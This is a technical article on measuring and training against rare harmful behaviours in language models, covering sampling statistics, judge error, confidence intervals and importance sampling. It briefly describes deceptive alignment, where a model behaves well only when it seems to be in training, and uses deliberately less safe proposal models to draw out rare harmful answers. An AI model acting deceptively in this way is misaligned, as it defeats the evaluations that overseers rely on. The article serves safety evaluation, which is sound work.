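# Estimating and Training Against the Rates of Rare Undesirable Model Behaviours

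## Behaviour rates and what it means to train against them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally picks each token at random, using probabilities that it recomputes at every step. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. So a model's safety depends partly on how often it gives out dangerous instructions, agrees with a user who is wrong, or takes unauthorised actions when working as an agent with tools.

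Even very rare behaviours matter because people use these systems so much. OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. Tests before release are far smaller, with evaluation sets that typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Developers still want to measure rare failures and train models to make them rarer, but both tasks require many samples because nearly every sample shows nothing wrong.

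### Rollouts, judges and estimates

A *rollout* is one complete run of a model on a prompt or task, from the first token to the last action. A *judge* is a classifier, a person or another language model that decides whether a rollout shows the behaviour in question. The *behaviour rate* is the probability that a rollout shows the behaviour. The *target model* is the model whose behaviour rate we want to know.

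The running example is a request for a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, taken from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Suppose a model complies with this request once in every 100,000 responses and otherwise refuses. Its behaviour rate on the prompt is 10<sup>-5</sup>.

That number depends on the judge as well as on the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, scored StrongREJECT answers with a judge that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given the same or higher rates. The judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. In the running example, if a judge catches every harmful email but flags one harmless refusal in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 10<sup>-3</sup>, a hundred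 times too high, however many rollouts the judge scores.

An *estimator* is a procedure that turns a finite number of rollouts into a guess at the rate. The obvious one is plain sampling, which means drawing rollouts from the target model, counting the failures and dividing by the total number of rollouts. An estimator's *bias* is the gap between its average guess over many repetitions and the true rate. Its *variance* measures how widely the guesses scatter across repetitions.

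Suppose a tester draws 1,000 rollouts in the running example, with a perfect judge. About 99 times in 100, the tester will see no failures and estimate a rate of zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, the tester will see one failure and estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high. These estimates average exactly 10<sup>-5</sup>, so plain sampling is unbiased, but that does not guarantee that any single estimate is useful. Their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 10<sup>-4</sup>, ten times the true rate, and none of the possible estimates is close to that rate. Low variance is not evidence of accuracy either, since an estimator that ignored the rollouts and always returned zero would have no variance and a bias of minus 10<sup>-5</sup>.

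### One prompt, many prompts, many uses

People use the word "rate" for at least three different things, and the literature has not settled on names for them.

The running example uses the rate for a single prompt, which Angell and colleagues call "query-risk" and Jones and colleagues call "elicitation probability". The prompt is fixed, and the only randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens.

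The average rate over a distribution of prompts reflects randomness in which prompt is drawn as well as in how the model samples its answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an extreme case in which the model always outputs its most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. The average is 10<sup>-5</sup> if every prompt has that rate, but also if one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time and the rest never do. In the second case, a million rollouts on a harmless prompt would find nothing, and a tester who tried 1,000 randomly drawn prompts would miss the dangerous ones about nine times in ten.

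Then there is the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses. If each use independently fails with probability *p*, all *n* uses pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The formula also holds for varied traffic if *p* is the average rate and each use draws its prompt independently. For a fixed list of prompts with different rates, one multiplies together each prompt's own chance of passing and subtracts the product from 1. Jones and colleagues call the result "aggregate risk". (Their "behavior frequency" is something else again: the share of prompts whose individual rate lies above a chosen threshold.)

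If the failure rate is *p* = 10<sup>-6</sup> per use and there are *n* = 1,000,000 uses a day, the expected number of failures is *np* = 1 a day. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>-6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which is very nearly 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%. About 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure rises to 99.9%. The expected count and the chance are easy to confuse because they nearly agree when *np* is small. At 100,000 uses, for example, the expected count is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5%. A footnote in Angell and colleagues applies this approximation at *np* = 1, where it would make a failure certain every day. Which figure matters depends on the harm. A developer will mostly care about the expected count for sycophancy, but about the chance of even one failure if nobody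 can undo it.

### What a few samples can tell

Many safety tests take a single *greedy* answer, for which the model chooses the most probable token at every step. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes this as the dominant set-up in research on robustness to attack, and one that yields over-optimistic results. A greedy answer is only one of the many answers the model could give. In the running example it would very likely be the same refusal every time, but it could still be a refusal if the model complied in a third of its ordinary rollouts. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT queries they tried, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per query.

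Drawing five ordinary samples instead of one greedy answer helps only with common failures. A prompt with a 1% failure rate passes all five about 95% of the time, one with a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> passes 99.995% of the time, and one that can never fail always passes. A tester who sees five refusals can barely tell these cases apart. Clean results on a few prompts also reveal little about the average failure rate, or about a month of use, because a small number of prompts may account for most of the risk.

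Angell and colleagues used another model to produce 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of the benchmark's queries. One query asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated the harm rate of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, at 5.0 × 10<sup>-12</sup> on the original wording and at 1.5 × 10<sup>-3</sup> on the worst rewording, which asked for ways to belittle someone based on their gender. If half the users typed each version, the average would be about 7.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, and practically all of it would come from the reworded version.

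A statement such as "the model fails once in 100,000 rollouts" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the prompts and their proportions. An unchanged model's average failure rate can rise when its users change their phrasing or when attackers find out which phrasing works. Wu and Hilton therefore require a formally specified input distribution before they estimate anything, and used artificial ones such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to construct an explicit distribution over prompts, so that others can reproduce it and compare several models on it. However, a distribution precise enough to reproduce may look little like real traffic, which also shifts from month to month. Angell and colleagues used off-the-shelf query sets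 and leave a realistic model of ordinary users' prompts to future work.

### Training on sampled rollouts

*Policy-gradient* training is the usual way to change how often a model does something. The model (the "policy") produces rollouts, a reward function scores each one, and the update adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward rollouts less probable. Repeated updates raise the average reward over the training prompts. Rewards vary a lot between rollouts, which makes the updates noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the expected reward for that prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this reduces the noise without biasing the update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline.

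When failures are rare, this procedure gets little training signal. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, the differences are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In the running example, that would happen to about 99.9% of groups of 128 rollouts. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, had the same problem at much higher failure rates when training a vision-language model to decline harmful requests. Of 598 candidate prompts, Han kept only the 130 for which the model's four sampled responses included at least one that was harmful and one that was not.

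### Penalties, ceilings and matches

An objective is defined on a rate when its value depends on how often a behaviour occurs across rollouts. Most such objectives in work on language models take one of three forms.

The simplest way to train against a behaviour rate is to penalise each failure. If each harmful rollout gets a penalty of 1 and every other rollout gets 0, the average penalty is the behaviour rate, so training that lowers the average lowers the rate. This doesn't require knowing the rate, because the judge scores each rollout separately and ordinary policy-gradient training can use those scores directly.

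A ceiling instead requires the rate to stay at or below a stated limit, such as one in a million, and leaves the model free to be as helpful as it can within that limit. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) treats "rate constraints" on classifiers, such as a requirement that 80% of predictions be positive. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalizes language models only when the expected cost exceeds a threshold, and notes that this enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". A single rollout is not enough to tell whether a model has exceeded its ceiling, because whether one deceptive email breaks the limit depends on how many others the model would have written, which the email's text doesn't show.

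Han's method sets a 10% limit on the rate of harmful assistance and another on the rate of refusing legitimate requests. It compares a running average over recent batches with each limit and increases the weight of the corresponding penalty while the average is too high. Each rollout is still scored individually, but the weight of the penalty depends on the estimated rate, so an error in the estimate can make the penalty too strong or too weak. One of Han's automatic judges overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, more than the 10% limit itself, and the penalty on refusals kept increasing even though an independent judge put unnecessary refusals at about 2%.

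Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, observe that many methods cap the average of some loss over a set of safety examples, and prove that such a cap does not control how often serious failures happen. An average loss of 0.05 could mean a loss of 0.05 on every example, or a loss of 1 on one example in twenty and none on the rest. They instead cap the fraction of examples whose loss grows by more than a set amount.

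The remaining form requires the rates in two contexts to match. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, give the example of a model that picks a certain wrong answer in 40% of rollouts when the prompt hints at that answer, and in 5% when the same question comes without the hint. Their training moves the first rate towards the second, so it should make a rollout that picks the hinted answer less probable. If the rate with the hint were 2%, training should make the same rollout more probable. One rollout is not enough to determine whether its probability should rise or fall, so Imran and colleagues sampled 128 rollouts for each version of each question.

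Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had the same problem when they trained a model to imitate biased coins and other random processes. No single "heads" is a wrong answer, but heads can come up too often or too rarely, and "a distribution is a property of many draws". Under GRPO, scoring a whole group and giving every member the same score doesn't solve this, because subtracting the mean then removes the signal. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, likewise found that rewarding each completion for correctness alone left the mix of languages in a model's answers uncontrolled. Matching rates across contexts also has a weakness as a safety goal, because two contexts with a rate of 40% satisfy it just as well as two with a rate of 5%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines this danger for methods that reward agreement without any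 labelled examples of good behaviour.

Training a model to keep a rate below a ceiling, or to match it between two contexts, requires estimating the rate throughout training, because each update can change it. With 128 rollouts per prompt, it is easy to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 5%. If the rates were 10<sup>-4</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup>, the same number of rollouts would show no failures in either context almost 99% of the time, and the rates would appear to match even though one is ten times the other. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an ordinary sampler yields an average of one failure per 1/*p* rollouts, where *p* is the failure rate. In the running example, that is one harmful email per 100,000 rollouts. Averaging one failure per update over 80 updates, the length of Han's run, would take 8 million rollouts.

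Statisticians have long had methods for making precise estimates from fewer samples. Importance sampling draws rollouts from a substitute model that fails more often, and weights each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the substitute. Multilevel splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, copies the prompts or partial responses that have got furthest, and multiplies together the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. Control variates are quantities that are easy to compute, are correlated with failures and have a known average. Their chance deviations from that average can be used to cancel part of the noise in the estimate.

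## Counting the rollouts that plain sampling needs

How much any of these methods saves depends on what plain sampling would have cost. Suppose a tester draws *n* independent rollouts from a model whose behaviour rate is *p*. The number of failures has mean *np* and variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* gives the estimated rate, and the standard deviation of that estimate over repetitions, its standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The *relative error* is the standard error divided by the rate itself:

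√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

When *p* is small, the relative error is very nearly 1/√(*np*), so precision depends on *np*, the expected number of failures. A relative error of 20% takes 25 expected failures, or about 25/*p* rollouts, which is 2.5 million at *p* = 10<sup>-5</sup>. Halving the error to 10% takes four times as many, or 10 million. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, also arrive at 10 million for a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that the same failure rate requires on the order of a million rollouts, which would yield about ten failures and a relative error of 32%.

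### When no failures appear

If none of *n* rollouts fails, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the result still limits how high the true rate *p* can plausibly be. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value is a 95% upper bound on the rate, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

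*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies such bounds to published safety tests. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, only bounds the rate at one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and a clean run on it gives a bound of one in 701.

To support a claim of "below one in a million", a tester needs 3 million rollouts with no failures, 4.7 million with one failure, or 6.3 million with two. The tester has to choose the number of rollouts in advance. If they plan on 3 million, see one failure and extend the run to 4.7 million, a model that fails at a rate of exactly one in a million gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

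To be likely to pass, the model also needs a failure rate well below the claimed limit. A model that fails on average once in 2 million rollouts satisfies "below one in a million", but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million rollouts without a failure. At one failure in 10 million, the chance is 74%.

### Telling a rate from half that rate

A developer who changes the training usually wants to know whether the change worked. Suppose it halved the failure rate, and the developer draws *n* rollouts each from the old and new models. The usual standard is 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the halving). To meet this standard, the expected gap between the two failure counts must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the gap's standard deviation.

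The expected counts are *np* and *np*/2, so the expected gap is *np*/2. Its standard deviation is about √(1.5*np*), since the variances of the two counts add. Setting *np*/2 equal to 2.80√(1.5*np*) gives *np* ≈ 47, or about 47/*p* rollouts per model. At *p* = 10<sup>-5</sup>, distinguishing about 47 failures from about 24 takes 4.7 million rollouts from each model.

Kaur calculates that detecting a halving from a rate of 1% takes 4,670 prompts per model. None of the eight suites is that large, and the best of them would detect it only 59% of the time. Smaller improvements take far more rollouts to detect. If a change reduces the rate by a tenth, detecting it takes about 1,500/*p* rollouts per model, or 150 million at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>.

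### Intervals for small counts

The most common 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the estimated rate because the true rate is unknown. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which large counts are approximately normally distributed, so it is unreliable when the tester sees only zero, one or two failures. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. With *p* = 10<sup>-5</sup> and 100,000 rollouts, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

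Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and measured how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal-approximation 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was small because the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In their title, they advise against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but with rare behaviours the number of failures has to be large, so even a million rollouts can be too few.

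The *Wilson interval* calculates the standard error from each candidate rate *θ* instead of from the estimate. It contains every *θ* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96√(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*) of *θ*, and its two ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. The *exact binomial interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its upper end is the rate at which a count no higher than the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance.

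For a million rollouts, the three 95% intervals are as follows, in failures per million:

| Failures seen | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 2.1 to 11.7 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 25 | 15.2 to 34.8 | 16.9 to 36.9 | 16.2 to 36.9 |

(The exact upper end for no failures is 3.7 rather than 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

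Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. But there is a case for the exact interval when failures are rare. When the expected number of failures is just under 0.18, a single failure puts the whole Wilson interval above the true rate, and its coverage drops to about 84%. Overstating the failure rate is safer than understating it, but of the three, only the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every rate.

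### False alarms from the judge

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. Suppose the true rate is 10<sup>-5</sup>, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one in 10,000 harmless rollouts. A million rollouts will produce about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, so about 91% of the flags are false and the measured rate is 11 times the true rate.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the judge flags, *a* the share of harmless rollouts that it flags, and *f* the share of all rollouts that it flags. Then *f* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*), a relationship that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses as its starting point. Solving for the rate gives

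*p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives in the same form for failure rates. In the example, *f* is 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> and the formula recovers 10<sup>-5</sup>.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge can barely tell failures from harmless rollouts. At low rates the correction is unstable even with an excellent judge, because the numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the tester thinks *a* is 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> when it is really 10<sup>-4</sup>, the corrected rate comes out as zero. False alarms also add noise, so even with *s* and *a* known exactly, reaching a 20% relative error takes about 27.5 million rollouts instead of 2.5 million.

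In practice, testers have to estimate *s* and *a* from rollouts that people have labelled, which adds error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a variance formula that includes this error. For a judge that catches nearly every failure, false alarms contribute about *a*/*m* to the variance, where *m* is the number of harmless rollouts with human labels. Keeping the standard error from that contribution alone to 20% of a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> would take 25 million labels. Without a judge, people could measure the rate to the same precision by labelling 2.5 million rollouts.

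Real calibration sets are far smaller than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. Even if it had made no mistakes on those 94, the rule of three would only have bounded its false-positive rate at about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 10<sup>-4</sup> takes 30,000 harmless examples without a false alarm. A calibration done on one model carries over to another only if the judge errs equally often on both, and training can change how often it errs by changing the style of the answers.

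It is usually better to have people, or a slower and more accurate judge, reread every flagged rollout. In the example that means 110 readings per million rollouts, and testers don't need to know *a*. Rereading doesn't recover the failures that the first judge missed. If the first judge catches 80% of failures, the confirmed count understates the rate by a fifth, and searching the unflagged rollouts for the rest would be slower than plain sampling. Testers can measure *s* on failures obtained another way, provided these resemble the model's own.

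### The cost of generating and judging

For illustration, the table assumes that each rollout is a short answer that costs 0.1 cents to generate and 0.02 cents to judge automatically. The dollar figures are the total cost of generating and judging enough rollouts to estimate the rate with 20% relative error.

| Rate | Clean rollouts to support "below this rate" | Rollouts for 20% relative error | Rollouts to tell it from half, both models | Generating | Judging |
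|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 300 | 2,500 | 9,400 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 3,000 | 25,000 | 94,000 | $25 | $5 |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 30,000 | 250,000 | 940,000 | $250 | $50 |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 300,000 | 2.5 million | 9.4 million | $2,500 | $500 |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 3 million | 25 million | 94 million | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> | 30 million | 250 million | 940 million | $250,000 | $50,000 |

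At these prices a developer could easily afford one measurement at 10<sup>-5</sup>. But an agent that works through a long task might cost a dollar per rollout, and generating the rollouts for the same measurement would then cost $2.5 million. Judging can cost even more than generation. A person who spent one minute on each of 2.5 million rollouts would need about 21 working years. Automatic judges give varying answers, and Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) note in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* that testers commonly query them several times per response, which multiplies the judging cost. Their method saves queries by concentrating them on the responses whose scores vary most. Control variates can also reduce the judging cost by combining many cheap scores with a few expensive ones.

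These rollout counts are for a single measurement. Repeating the 10<sup>-5</sup> measurement after each of 80 training updates would take 200 million rollouts, plus any the trainer needs to estimate gradients.

### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt

To estimate an average rate over many prompts, a tester must decide how many prompts to try and how many rollouts to draw on each. Suppose the tester picks *N* prompts at random and draws *M* rollouts on each, for a total of *T* = *NM*. The variance of the estimated average is

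(*M* × *V*<sub>between</sub> + *V*<sub>within</sub>)/*T*,

where *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variance of the rate from prompt to prompt and *V*<sub>within</sub> is the average variance of a single rollout's outcome on a given prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same formula for a different average, and points out that if new prompts are free, *M* = 1 is best.

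In the earlier case, one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time and the rest never do. With 2.5 million prompts and one rollout on each, the relative error is 20%. With the same number of rollouts split across 25,000 prompts, 100 on each, it is 66%, because the sample will contain only two or three of the dangerous prompts. So the 25/*p* rule holds for an average only if each rollout gets a fresh prompt. Failures can be this concentrated in practice. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, and in three of their combinations of model and problem, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the errors.

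If writing or collecting a prompt costs *c*<sub>p</sub> and a rollout costs *c*<sub>r</sub>, the best number of rollouts per prompt is

*M* = √(*c*<sub>p</sub>*V*<sub>within</sub>/(*c*<sub>r</sub>*V*<sub>between</sub>)).

In the same example, *V*<sub>within</sub> is nine times *V*<sub>between</sub>, so if a prompt costs as much as 100 rollouts, the tester should draw 30 rollouts from each prompt. Rewording existing prompts adds variety more cheaply than writing new ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its plan was therefore to add questions until they ran out and then add rewordings.

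When the list of prompts is fixed, the tester can still give some prompts more rollouts than others. The best division, called Neyman allocation, is proportional to √(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)), where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the failure rate on prompt *i*. For rare failures this is roughly the square root of the rate, so a prompt that fails 100 times as often gets ten times as many rollouts. The tester doesn't know the rates beforehand, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first runs the same small number of rollouts on every prompt and uses the results to divide the remaining rollouts. Over 107 combinations of benchmark and model, this reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with 8 rollouts per prompt and by 33.6% with 64. Perfect knowledge of the rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

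Those were ordinary accuracy tests, and a pilot is much less informative about rare failures. A few dozen rollouts on a prompt with a failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup> will nearly always contain no failures. A tester who used only those rollouts would estimate the prompt's variance as zero and give it as few further rollouts as possible. Shen and colleagues avoid this by pooling information across prompts, which keeps every estimated variance above zero. But if no prompt produces a failure in the pilot, the results give no reason to favour one prompt over another.

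Repeating some tasks helps show how precise a score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du et al., 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but a tester who sees only one run can't know that they agree. Using 1,100 runs to attempt every task once and repeat 220 of them gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. When failures are rare, nearly all such pairs of runs would agree, even on a dangerous prompt.

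However a test divides its rollouts among prompts, its report has to make clear whether it counts prompts or rollouts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out the rate per response.

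Finding out which individual prompts are dangerous takes even more rollouts, because each prompt needs its own sample. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, or 3.13 million answers per model. For Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, 82% of the requests produced no harmful answers. By the rule of three, each of those results shows only that the rate for that request is below about 3 in 10,000.

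## Sampling from a less safe model and reweighting: importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a substitute model, called the *proposal*, and weights each rollout by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. This ratio is the rollout's *importance weight*. If the proposal writes a particular deceptive email 25,000 times as often as the target does, each sample of that email counts as 1/25,000 of a failure.

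### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the target model produces the rollout *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the proposal does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in *x* and 0 if not. The behaviour rate *p* is the total probability of all the failing rollouts:

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*).

A tester who samples from the proposal sees *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) instead of *P*(*x*). The weight *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) undoes the difference. The tester therefore draws *n* rollouts from the proposal and calculates

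estimated rate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)*h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

All *n* terms have the same expectation, so the proof that this is unbiased takes two lines:

E[estimated rate] = Σ *Q*(*x*) × (*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) × *h*(*x*)

= Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) = *p*.

The cancellation fails if the target can produce some failure that the proposal cannot. Angell and colleagues therefore require a proposal that can produce everything the target can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses the weaker condition that the proposal can produce every failure the target can. A proposal that met this condition but never refused would still give an unbiased estimate.

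How precise the estimate is depends on the variance, which the same paper splits into two parts. Let *r* be the proposal's own failure rate, and let *v* be the relative variance of the weights among its failures (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The relative error of the estimate is then

√(((1 + *v*)/*r* − 1)/*n*).

Plain sampling is the special case where *r* = *p* and *v* = 0. A good proposal makes *r* large while keeping *v* small.

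The ideal proposal is the target model conditioned on failure, *Q*\*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*)/*p*. It always fails, and its failures occur in the same proportions as the target's. Every weight equals *p*, so a single rollout gives the exact failure rate. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown rate, and running the target until it fails takes 1/*p* rollouts on average. A practical proposal should instead approximate it.

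### A worked example

Suppose the target model can respond to the request for a deceptive email in only three ways. It can refuse, write an email saying the victim's account is locked, or write one promising a refund.

| Response | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.99999 | 0.5 | about 2 |
| "Account locked" email | 8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.25 | 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
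| "Refund" email | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.25 | 0.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |

Ten rollouts from the proposal might contain five refusals, three "account locked" emails and two "refund" emails. The refusals contribute nothing, and the estimate is

(3 × 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> + 2 × 0.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup>)/10 = 1.12 × 10<sup>-5</sup>,

against a true rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>. Here *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.36, so a relative error of 20% takes 43 rollouts instead of 2.5 million. If the proposal wrote the two emails with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, the same 4:1 ratio as the target, it would take 25.

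The example also shows that importance sampling makes the judge's false alarms more damaging. If the judge wrongly flagged one of the five refusals, that refusal would have a weight of 2 and the estimate would rise to 0.2, 20,000 times the true rate. A tester can look for such errors by rereading the flagged rollouts with the largest weights first, since a false alarm on an ordinary refusal will be near the top.

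### Why long responses are hard

Real responses are sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the weight is also a product:

*w*(*x*) = Π *P*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | earlier tokens)/*Q*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | earlier tokens).

The logarithm of the weight is therefore a sum of log-ratios, one per token. Suppose these log-ratios vary independently across the proposal's failures, each with a variance of 0.01 and so a standard deviation of 0.1, which means each ratio fluctuates by about 10%. Over *L* tokens the sum has variance *s* = 0.01*L* and is roughly normal, so the weight is roughly lognormal. If the mean of the log-weight is *m*, the mean weight is e<sup>*m* + *s*/2</sup> and the mean squared weight is e<sup>2*m* + 2*s*</sup>. Dividing the second by the square of the first gives e<sup>*s*</sup>,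 so the relative variance is e<sup>*s*</sup> − 1.

The last column of the table assumes that half the proposal's rollouts fail.

| Tokens | Relative variance of the weights | Rollouts for 20% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | e<sup>0.5</sup> − 1 = 0.65 | 57 |
| 200 | e<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 6.4 | 344 |
| 500 | e<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 147 | 7,400 |
| 1,000 | e<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 22,025 | 1.1 million |
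| 2,000 | e<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 4.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 24 billion |

At a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, plain sampling needs 2.5 million rollouts, regardless of their length. With this mismatch between the models, importance sampling loses its advantage at about 1,080 tokens. Real log-ratios are not independent, and positive correlation between them would make the variance grow even faster.

An agent can write tens of thousands of tokens in one task. At 20,000 tokens, the same mismatch per token gives a relative variance of about 10<sup>87</sup>. Reducing it to e<sup>2</sup> − 1 would require cutting the fluctuation in each ratio from 10% to 1%, and a proposal that close to the target may not fail much more often than the target does. Text from users or tools does not add to the variance, because it has the same probability whichever model is running and cancels from the weight. A model's private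 reasoning does add to it, even if the judge reads only the final answer. Angell and colleagues give the estimator for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but do not test it in either setting.

The practical remedy is to use a proposal that differs from the target for only a few tokens. To do this for an agent, the tester would have to know roughly where in the task the agent decides to misbehave.

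### Early work: searching for prompts

In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran experiments with prompts of 21 to 34 tokens and single-token responses, always taking the model's most probable token. Their paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, presents estimates of low probabilities as a possible way to mitigate worst-case behaviour, including "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only when it seems to be in training.

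Wu and Hilton chose tokens that a model would almost never output and estimated how likely a random prompt was to produce them. Their proposals were therefore distributions over prompts, and each prompt's weight was its original probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

Their *independent token gradient* method keeps the tokens of the prompt independent but changes the probability of each. It uses the gradient as a linear approximation to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's logit (the model's raw score for that token, before conversion to a probability). It then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(*g*/*T*), where *g* is the average gradient and *T* controls how far the new distribution, called the proposal, departs from the original. Changing the proposal changes the average gradient, so the method repeats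 the calculation over 256 batches of prompts.

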